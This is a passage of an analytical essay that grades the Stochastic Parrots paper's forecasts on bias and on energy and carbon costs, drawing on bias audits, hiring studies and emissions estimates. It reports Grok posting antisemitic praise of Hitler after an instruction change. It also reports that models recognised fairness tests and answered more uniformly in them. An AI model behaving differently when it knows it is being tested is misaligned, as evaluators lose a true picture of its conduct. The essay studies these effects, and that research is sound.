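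These results describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they make toxic text sound more common than it was. Given no opening, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text in 33% of its sets of 25. If the attempts are independent, about 1.6% of individual texts were toxic (1 − 0.67^(1/25)). Gehman and colleagues also ran the scorer on GPT-2's training text and rated 4.3% of the documents toxic. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a web page is much longer than the snippets GPT-2 wrote, but they give no sign of amplification. The paper is cited for the claim that models "even amplify" bias, but it is good evidence only that they reproduce it.

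Gehman and colleagues also found good evidence that the training text caused the toxicity. GPT-2 had a 48% chance of producing a toxic continuation from a harmless opening. Further training on non-toxic pages lowered that to 23%, while further training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. Jeff Dean complained that the Parrots paper ignored work on reducing bias, and remedies did exist in 2020. The better ones at least halved the problem, but none removed it.

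A more notorious result came out two months before the Parrots paper. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 completions were violent. With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", about 15% were. Asked to complete an analogy, GPT-3 paired "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. They counted a completion as violent if it contained any string on a list that included "shot" and "ax", so a story they print about two men ordering shots of vodka would count. But they used the same list for every religion, so this crude method can't explain the gap.

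Abid and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 had amplified the bias in its training text, because they didn't have that text. They did find that it was not repeating a few memorised headlines, since the weapons, places and circumstances varied from one completion to the next.

### The same tests after post-training

Post-training greatly weakened these effects. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the Muslim test on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. People checked the completions that the word list flagged. InstructGPT wrote few violent completions, and the bias against Muslims was weak. However, replacing the word "Muslims" with common Muslim names made violent completions several times more frequent. ChatGPT did much worse than InstructGPT on the original wording, though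 still better than GPT-3.

In 2023, Meta tested its Llama 2 models for toxicity with prompts about minority groups. The largest model wrote toxic text 24.6% of the time before post-training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained ones did.

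The forecast therefore did well for models trained only to predict text. The crude tests now mostly find little bias in the chatbots people use. Researchers have turned to subtler tests, in which the prompt never mentions the group or the model doesn't have to express an opinion about it.

### Dialect

The best-known of the subtler tests is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It adapts a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked what the writer was like and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

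Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All five linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures are evidence of an association inside the models, but they don't measure the size of any real injustice, because no court would decide a case this way.

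When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive. To see what training on human ratings had changed, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3. Opinions about African Americans had become much more favourable, while prejudice against the dialect had stayed about the same. They attribute this to developers knowing about open racism and removing it through filters and human ratings, while nobody had thought to look for prejudice against a dialect. Larger models showed less open prejudice and more dialect prejudice, which fits the concern about model size in the Parrots paper.

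One of their findings looks like amplification. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any Americans expressed in a series of surveys going back to 1933. But this comparison doesn't show whether the models amplified the bias in their training text. People may hold back when a researcher asks them about race, whereas the web contains plenty of mock dialect written to ridicule its speakers. A model that exactly reproduced such text would also look worse than the surveys.

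Later work suggests the prejudice has lasted, at least in open-weight models (those anyone can download). Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten of them on how they rated people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked more negative adjectives with African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than with standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than American English for tenants but worse for roommates. An LLM wrote the Nigerian sentences, and only two native speakers checked them, so they may not fully match how Nigerians write.

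The size of the gap also depends on the test. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap when a model compares two texts directly than when it scores them one at a time. "Amplifies" in the title refers to this difference between tests, not to an increase over the bias in the training data. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, although naming the race had made Hofmann's models more favourable. The researchers then reduced the gap by training models to give both versions of a tweet the same score.

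### Word associations

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast between open and hidden bias using a test from psychology. GPT-4 did almost perfectly on standard bias tests. For example, when a question involved a stereotype but didn't give enough information to answer, it correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two labels after each. With the labels "Julia" and "Ben", a model that gave Julia all seven wedding words and Ben all seven office words would score 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1, the maximum. A score of 0 means no bias.

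Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias in the expected direction for most of the 21 stereotypes they tested. Given the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. The models' decisions were also biased, though less than their word associations. When GPT-4 had to match a Black and a White candidate with jobs as a secretary and an executive, it tended to make the Black candidate the secretary.

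It is easy to read too much into the word test. The model gets a list of words, half pleasant and half unpleasant, and two labels to attach to them, which looks like a sorting puzzle. The words "black" and "white" also had good and bad connotations long before anyone applied them to people. The decision tasks are less open to these objections, but they force the model to give one candidate the worse job.

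Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models using 15 of the stereotypes. They ran each family with and without reasoning:

| Model family | Mean bias score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
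| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four model families still scored well above zero. With it, the scores of the OpenAI and Claude models fell by about two thirds. The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Apsel and Jones could only instruct Llama to think step by step, which may be why its score didn't change. Many chatbots now reason by default, so tests that switch reasoning off may overstate the bias users encounter.

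### Hiring

Hiring audits come closest to real decisions. A researcher takes one application, changes only the candidate's name, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Economists have long used the same method on human employers. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

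Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap found among human employers. All 13 models released from 2024 on either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while the newer models favoured women or showed no gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal, but did not test this.

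Newer models may show hardly any racial gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the ratings, minority applicants may have had a very small advantage, of about 0.05 on a five-point scale. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference the researchers measured.

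Other recent audits still find bias against women, depending on the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women with identical qualifications. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers had added words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and these accounted for a large part of the gap. A salary estimate is also partly a guess about actual pay, and women do earn less. A model can estimate lower pay for women without recommending it, but an employer who used the estimate to set pay would repeat the inequality.

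*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six models gave women lower scores when the job advert used assertive language. The effect came mainly from a label stating the candidate's group outright, which few résumés contain. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported a gap in the opposite direction. When they added realistic company details to the prompt, models that had seemed fair favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

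These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models, questions and cues all differ. But they do rule out the simple forecast that models will go on discriminating the way employers do. The GPT-3.5 result fits that forecast very well, but most of the later results don't.

### Whose opinions chatbots express

The Parrots paper was more specific than people usually remember about which views models might amplify. Bender and colleagues wrote that, for American and British English, "white supremacist and misogynistic, ageist, etc. views are overrepresented in the training data", beyond their share of the population, and that this sets models up to amplify them. They didn't measure those views. Their evidence was mostly about who uses the web, and a site with many young male users doesn't necessarily have many white supremacists. The survey behind their Reddit figures also found that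 people who got news on Reddit were much more likely than other Americans to call themselves liberal.

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The answers of models without post-training were closest to those of people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. In 2024 David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Models without post-training scored near the centre, but their answers were often too incoherent to mean much.

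Such questionnaires are unreliable. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model forced to pick an option on a political test may give a different view when it can answer freely. Still, a different method is unlikely to show that the models hold white supremacist views. The American government had the opposite worry in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only models that met its standard of neutrality.

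The paper's broader claim, that models absorb the views of dominant groups, has held up better. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that a model's answers to international survey questions resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries more than those of people elsewhere. In an August 2026 interview for Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning*, Gebru said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and called Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male". "Western" is a well-supported description of the models too, but wealthy, educated liberals in rich countries are a different kind of dominant group from the one the paper singled out.

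A major chatbot came closest to the paper's description in July 2025. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted replies praising Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Shortly before, xAI had added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted posts and removed the line. It later apologised and blamed a software change, live for 16 hours, that gave Grok instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI said the underlying language model had not changed.

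Grok could write such things because it had learned them from text, as Bender and colleagues said models would. But it had already learned them before July, and other companies' chatbots, trained on much of the same web text, were not praising Hitler. The difference in July was a few lines of instructions. A company decides which of the many views and tones in the training text its chatbot will use, and it can choose badly on purpose or by accident. The Parrots paper attributed the danger mainly to the data. It barely considered that a developer might steer a finished model's opinions, apart from remarking that further training might help a model catch up with changing social views.

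### Why bias tests cannot be exhaustive

Bender and colleagues gave three reasons why no set of tests can find every bias in a model. The automatic tools researchers usually use to measure bias, such as toxicity scorers, have biases of their own. Researchers have to know in advance which groups to test for, and the groups that matter differ between cultures. Deciding what counts as biased or inappropriate means taking sides in arguments that society has not settled.

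All three have held up. Gehman and colleagues had already checked their toxicity scorer against their own judgement on small samples, and it agreed with them on 88% of web pages but only 80% of GPT-2's texts. Newer studies rely less on such scorers, but their results still depend heavily on the method, as the hiring audits show. Researchers also need to know which groups to test for, which is why nobody had measured chatbots' prejudice against African American English until Hofmann's team did, three years after the paper. Judging the hiring results also requires a view of fairness. Gao and colleagues consider a preference for Black-sounding names as unacceptable as the reverse, but someone who wants hiring to make up for existing discrimination might disagree.

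Models can also recognise a bias test, a difficulty the paper did not mention. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked the four candidates equal every time. This is weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants, who are never identical. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models called it a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no significant racial gap.

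The argument that tests are never exhaustive is a problem for the critics, because it can explain away any reassuring result. If a model shows no bias, they can reply that the researchers may have chosen the wrong group or the wrong question. Hofmann's study shows that this reply is sometimes correct, but it counts in the paper's favour only if somebody finds the hidden bias, as Hofmann's team did.

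### Grades

| Statement | Specificity (0–4) | Falsifiable by December 2026 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list filters remove text by and about minorities | 3 | Yes | Borne out |
| Language models will reproduce the biases in their training text | 2 | Yes | Borne out for models trained only on text; partly borne out for chatbots |
| Language models will amplify those biases | 3 | Yes, with access to the training text | Undecidable |
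| White supremacist and misogynist views will be over-represented in what models write | 2 | Yes | Not borne out for chatbots |

The statement about filters scores 3 because Bender and colleagues named the word list, the dataset and one of the groups affected. It was more a testable claim about current practice than a forecast, and somebody soon checked it.

The claim that models reproduce bias gets a split grade because post-training removed most of the crude stereotypes but left the prejudice against dialects in every model that researchers tested for it. The claim that models amplify bias scores a point more for specificity because it requires them to be more biased than their training text. It is undecidable because the studies here compare models with surveys, employers or other models, but not with the text they learned from. Hadas Kotek and colleagues came close to testing it in 2023,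 when they found that LLMs linked jobs with men and women more strongly than either employment statistics or people's perceptions would justify.

The grade for direction covers the opinions chatbots express and the choices they make between men and women in most of the recent hiring audits. The Parrots paper's claim was about the training data, and it wrote only that models trained on that data were set up to amplify such views. Whether web text over-represents white supremacist views remains undecided, because counting who writes online doesn't show what they write.

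## Energy use and carbon emissions

Data centres meter their electricity, but developers rarely publish the readings, so outsiders usually estimate a model's energy use from the number of chips and the hours they ran. In the Parrots paper, Bender and colleagues relied on one such estimate, which was 88 times too high. Even so, training a leading LLM now emits far more carbon than that estimate.

### What Bender and colleagues wrote

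Bender and colleagues reported that the average person causes about 5 tonnes of CO₂ emissions a year, while one procedure for training a model had emitted 284 tonnes, a figure they took from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). They also stated that environmental impact grows with model size.

They then suggested that inference, meaning running a trained model to answer requests, "might greatly outweigh" training in the long run for models in commercial use, but did not say by how much.

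Their third argument was that the communities least likely to benefit from LLMs are the most likely to suffer from climate change. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic.

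Finally, they recommended that researchers consider environmental impact first. Their section does not forecast how much electricity AI would use.

### The 284 tonnes

The figure comes from a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best. David So and colleagues at Google ran one to improve the Transformer, a machine-translation model, and named the winning design the Evolved Transformer. Their search tried about 15,000 designs and took 979 million training steps in all.

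Strubell and colleagues did not run this search. They took the number of steps from So's paper and worked out how long a standard machine with eight graphics chips would need for them, assuming that each step trained the larger version of the Transformer. That gave 274,120 hours. The machine drew about 1.515 kilowatts, and the average data centre used 1.58 units of electricity for every unit that reached its computers, mainly because of cooling:

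274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh

At the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, this comes to about 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

By the same method, training the Transformer once emitted 192 pounds (87 kilograms), over 3,000 times less. Strubell and colleagues listed both numbers under the heading "Training one model", so readers could easily mistake the larger one for the emissions from an ordinary training run. Journalists did, and the claim that training one AI model emits as much as five cars over their lifetimes spread widely. Bender and colleagues did mention the search, but they wrote that Strubell's team had trained the model this way, when the team had only estimated what someone else's search would have emitted.

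### Google's correction

A month after the Parrots paper came out, a group at Google published the actual figure. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the emissions of So's search at 3.2 tonnes. They had the records of the run, and So was one of them. Four differences explain the gap:

| Difference from Strubell's assumptions | Overestimate |
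|---|---|
| The search trained a smaller version of the Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Each step processed an eighth as much text | 8 times |
| Google's own chips did the same work with less energy | 3.3 times |
| Google's data centre used less electricity for cooling and other overheads | 1.4 times |

Multiplied together before rounding, these four differences give a factor of 88. Only the first two are mistakes. Strubell and colleagues were estimating what the search would emit on ordinary chips in an average American data centre. The correct figure is 15.2 tonnes, so they were off by a factor of nearly 19. The other two differences arise only when their estimate is compared with what the search emitted at Google.

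Patterson and colleagues accepted some of the blame. They wrote that So's paper had scattered the necessary details over several subsections, and that outsiders could hardly have worked out the answer. Strubell seems to have cooperated, because Patterson and colleagues thanked Strubell in the acknowledgements for several suggestions, including adding figures for five large models.

Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent (a unit that includes other greenhouse gases). They used chip speed and power measurements from OpenAI and the average carbon content of American electricity. The estimate helped the critics' case, because the best-known number in the Parrots paper, though far too high for the translation search it described, was only about half the estimate for GPT-3.

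The same table undermines the claim that environmental impact grows with model size, at least if size means parameters. Google's Switch Transformer, which activates only a small part of its network for each token, had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a seventh as much energy to train (179 megawatt-hours). Both models also appear in Bender and colleagues' table.

Jeff Dean, a co-author of the correction, had complained that the Parrots paper ignored work on energy efficiency. His complaint was only partly fair. The paper cited a workshop on efficient language processing, tools for measuring energy use and advice to run experiments where electricity is cleaner. But it did not estimate how much these measures could save, and Patterson and colleagues showed that the right choices of model, chip and data centre could cut emissions by a factor of 100 or more.

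### The forecast of a plateau

A year later, many of the same researchers made their own forecast in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). The title sounds unconditional, but the forecast is for the end of the decade and depends on everyone in machine learning adopting four practices: choosing an efficient network design, using chips built for machine learning, renting space in an efficient cloud data centre, and picking a location with clean electricity.

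"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" (2022) gave GLaM as its best example. GLaM, a Google language model, came out about 18 months after GPT-3 and outperformed it. Training GLaM took 2.8 times less energy than training GPT-3 and used electricity with about a fifth of the carbon, so it emitted about 14 times less. The paper also measured machine learning's share of Google's electricity use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The share was between 10% and 15% each time, and the paper concluded that machine learning's energy use was "not skyrocketing".

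However, Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, according to the two papers. If machine learning kept a steady share of that total, its consumption also rose by about a quarter.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat tested the forecast in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), using a database of notable models from the research group Epoch AI. They had enough information to estimate the footprint of 234 of the 897 models. For each, they multiplied the hours of chip use by the chips' maximum power, then added estimates for the rest of the server, cooling and hardware manufacture. Energy use and emissions grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Emissions still trended upward when the researchers assumed electricity had become 25% cleaner every year from 2019.

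Developers followed some of the advice by using increasingly energy-efficient chips, but training runs grew faster than the chips improved. Morand and colleagues call this a rebound effect, in which efficiency gains encourage people to use more. Their data fit that explanation but don't prove it, because developers may have wanted bigger models anyway, in which case less efficient chips would have used even more energy.

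*Counting Carbon* (2023) found results closer to what Patterson and colleagues expected. In a sample of 95 models from nine years, emissions did not rise consistently within each task, and those of translation models had fallen since 2019. The two results are compatible because doing the same task takes less energy over time, as with GLaM, but developers kept moving on to harder tasks.

The forecast still has a few years to run. It also depended on a condition that arguably was never met, since some developers now train models on electricity from gas turbines beside the data centre. This defends the paper's text, which states the condition, but not its title, which leaves it out.

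### Training estimates for recent models

OpenAI has not published the energy used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Morand and colleagues estimate the energy at 32.8 gigawatt-hours (million kilowatt-hours) and the emissions at about 15,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a fifth of which came from making the hardware. That is 25 times the energy used to train GPT-3 and over 50 times the emissions that Bender and colleagues quoted. The estimate assumes 57 million hours of chip time and the average carbon intensity of American electricity.

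Such estimates can be several times too high or too low. For BLOOM, an open model whose developers had published their own measurements, Morand and colleagues' method gave 220 tonnes instead of 50 to 80, because it relied on wrong assumptions about where the model was trained and what electricity was used. All their figures also leave out the experiments before the final run, which can account for at least half of the total.

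Meta is one of the few large developers that have published emissions for their models. It reported 11,390 tonnes for training the Llama 3.1 family in 2024, based on the electricity grids its data centres used, and zero after counting the renewable energy it had bought to match its consumption. The usual accounting rules allow both figures, so readers need to know which one a company is quoting.

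Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours, roughly 240 times as much as GPT-3. The figure is uncertain because xAI did not publish the details, but it would have to be many times too high to suggest that training energy had levelled off.

### A year of inference against one training run

The suggestion about inference was already common knowledge in the industry. Patterson and colleagues' 2021 paper cites 2019 estimates that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work, according to NVIDIA, or 90%, according to Amazon's cloud business. Google's measurements also showed that inference took most of its machine-learning energy. However, these figures covered all kinds of machine learning, including product recommendations and image recognition, which billions of people used every day. LLMs were rarely used on that scale in 2021.

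Developers have since published some figures for a single request. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of CO₂ equivalent. The energy figure includes cooling and idle machines but excludes training, images and video. The emissions figure reflects Google's clean energy purchases. At the average carbon intensity of US electricity in 2020, which Patterson and colleagues used, the same prompt would emit about 0.1 grams. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how he got the number.

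These amounts are tiny for any one user. Sending ten such prompts a day for a year would cause about 0.4 kilograms of emissions at the higher rate, while the average person emits 5 tonnes a year. Total emissions depend on how many people send prompts.

A rough comparison between a year of ChatGPT and one training run needs three assumptions:

- Users send 2.5 billion messages a day, the number OpenAI gave in July 2025, and this stays the same all year.
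- Each message takes 0.34 watt-hours, as Altman wrote.
- The training run is GPT-4's, at 32.8 gigawatt-hours.

The year's inference is then:

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 ≈ 310 GWh

This is about nine and a half times the energy of the training run, and the messages would use more energy than training after 39 days. With Google's lower figure per message, the ratio falls to about 6.7. Doubling the training energy to allow for earlier experiments lowers the ratio to between 3 and 5, so inference still uses more energy than training.

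The comparison is much closer for a newer model, Grok 4, whose training used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, the same amount ChatGPT would use in a year. Companies also train many models and run many more experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on serving users. A company racing to build its next model can therefore use more computing for research and training than for inference, even if each successful model eventually uses far more energy in service than in training.

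Inference probably accounts for a growing share of energy use because people now give the models more demanding tasks. The International Energy Agency's April 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, long reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. If 1% of the messages in the calculation used 1,000 times as much energy, the annual total would rise to about 3,400 gigawatt-hours. Per-message figures for short text prompts are therefore a poor guide to the energy use of a service that also handles these heavier requests.

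### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 in 2030. Consumption rose by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at data centres that focus on AI. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the total. Much of the electricity data centres used was for ordinary computing such as email, video and business software.

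Data centres' electricity use is growing much faster than it did before the Parrots paper. Patterson and colleagues noted in 2022 that it had risen by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while computing capacity grew by 550%. Electricity use now grows by nearly three times that 6% in a single year.

Data centres used about 70 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, still only around a twelfth of the world's increase. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) lists industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main causes of the increase.

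Emissions are harder to estimate than electricity use. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) describes a Harvard study of 403 of the largest American data centres. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than half of it from fossil fuels, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions. Francesca Dominici, the senior researcher, said this was two to three times what earlier studies had found.

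An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), reported more than 52 million tons, twice the published total, for the same number of data centres over the same months. Most of the difference comes from the estimated carbon intensity of the electricity. The earlier version implies about 560 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, 52% above the American average, while the published totals imply about 310 grams, below the average. This twofold difference between versions of one careful study is a reasonable guide to how uncertain such totals are. The study also covers all the work the data centres did, not only AI, and most of the recent growth in AI came after the study period.

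The IEA expects global emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. That puts current emissions at around 175 million tonnes, roughly half a percent of the world's CO₂ emissions from energy.

These projections could be too low if they leave out manufacturing or AI's effect on power companies' plans. Vanderbauwhede (2026), in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres*, argues that making the servers adds considerably to emissions. He also argues that power companies are keeping fossil-fuel plants open because they expect demand from AI, and will sell the electricity even if that demand never arrives. Developers of American data centres are planning their own gas plants, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these worldwide by 2030, though only about a fifth of the American projects have started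 clearing land or building. But technology companies also signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

### Who bears the cost

The clearest local case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in 2024 to train Grok. The local grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, none of which had an air-pollution permit. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

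The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood in an area that already had an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. How much the turbines have worsened the air is disputed. Researchers at the University of Tennessee reported that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since it opened. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the tests lasted only two days and did not cover ozone, the main component of smog.

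This is very close to what Bender and colleagues described, as they had noted that marginalised people suffer most from environmental racism even in rich countries. Most of the people who breathe the exhaust do not benefit from Grok, although the city does collect taxes from the project. But Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned with climate change, and one notorious site cannot show that data centres are usually built in poor or Black neighbourhoods. Many of the largest are in northern Virginia, in some of the richest counties in the United States.

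Electricity prices affect many more people. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand is high. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres. Customers pay most of that through their bills, and poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity.

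New electricity demand does not always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. The IEA similarly concludes that prices fall if there is spare capacity and rise if utilities have to build more. PJM was short of capacity, so its customers paid higher prices. Price increases follow the condition of the local grid more closely than income.

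The climate argument is harder to test. People in the Maldives have done little to cause climate change and will suffer badly from it. But if data centres cause half a percent of emissions, and LLMs only part of that, LLMs cause a very small part of the harm. *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (Bird, 2026) repeats the charge in much stronger terms. It says that climate disasters and mining, made worse by data centres, drive people from their lands, but it does not estimate how many.

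Bender and colleagues also assumed that these people would get little in return. Google Translate added Dhivehi in May 2022, just over a year after the Parrots paper. Patterson and colleagues had argued in 2021 that large translation models help small languages most. GShard, a Google model that translated 100 languages into English, improved translation from Yoruba more than from Spanish, and its training emitted 4.3 tonnes. Bird doubts this will go much further, because most of the world's smaller languages have no standard writing system and will never supply enough text to train a good model. He also notes that most people speak several languages and already use a more widespread one to get information. They could use a chatbot in that language, though that would not help the language they speak at home.

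### Putting the environmental cost first

Few developers have followed the recommendation. Only 15% of the notable models in the Epoch AI database have both a training time and a chip count, the minimum for a good estimate. Patterson and colleagues also asked researchers to publish energy use and emissions, and Google did so for several models in 2021. The companies that train the largest models now seldom give enough detail.

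Governments and companies have started to ask for the same thing. At the United Nations climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, negotiators launched a voluntary pledge to run data centres on clean energy and to be more open about their power use, water use and emissions. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, told the meeting that promises of future savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now", Borenstein and McDermott report.

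Weighing the environment first, as advised, might not have changed much about training. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of CO₂ at about $190. At that price, the 15,000 tonnes from training GPT-4 did nearly $3 million of harm, while Altman has said the training cost more than $100 million. A developer that counted the climate damage in full would have paid about 3% more and gone ahead. The case for weighing the environment first is stronger when a company decides where to build and how to power the site. The harm from the Memphis turbines falls on one neighbourhood, and xAI could have avoided it by waiting for grid power.

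### Grades

| Statement | Specificity (0–4) | Falsifiable by December 2026 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of CO₂ | 3 | Yes | Not borne out; the figure was 3.2 tonnes |
| Environmental impact grows with model size | 1 | Yes | Partly borne out |
| Inference may use far more energy than training in the long run | 2 | Partly | Borne out for widely used models |
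| The people who benefit least bear the cost | 2 | Partly | Partly borne out |
| Researchers should weigh the environmental cost first | 2 | No | Does not apply |
| *Rival forecast:* if everyone adopts good practices, the carbon footprint of training will plateau and then shrink this decade | 3 | Partly | Undecidable as worded; the unconditional title is not borne out so far |

Bender and colleagues took the 284-tonne figure from a published paper and could not have known the true figure, which Google released a month later. The grade is for the number's accuracy, and the error was mostly due to Strubell's assumption and Google's delay in releasing its figure.

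The statement about model size is graded "partly borne out" because the largest training runs have used more and more energy, but a model with more parameters can need much less energy than a smaller one. The statement about inference would be graded "partly borne out" if it were about whole companies. Bender and colleagues deserve only a little credit for the inference statement because NVIDIA and Amazon had published similar claims two years earlier.

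The claim about justice is graded "partly". Data centres burdened people who had not asked for them, both in Memphis and through the PJM auction. But prices do not rise everywhere, and some of the benefits have reached speakers of smaller languages, including Dhivehi.

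## Whether training data can be audited

Developers are as secretive about their training text as about their electricity use. Bender and colleagues anticipated this in the Parrots paper and called it documentation debt, a term programmers already used for unexplained code. They define it as a situation in which datasets are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc".

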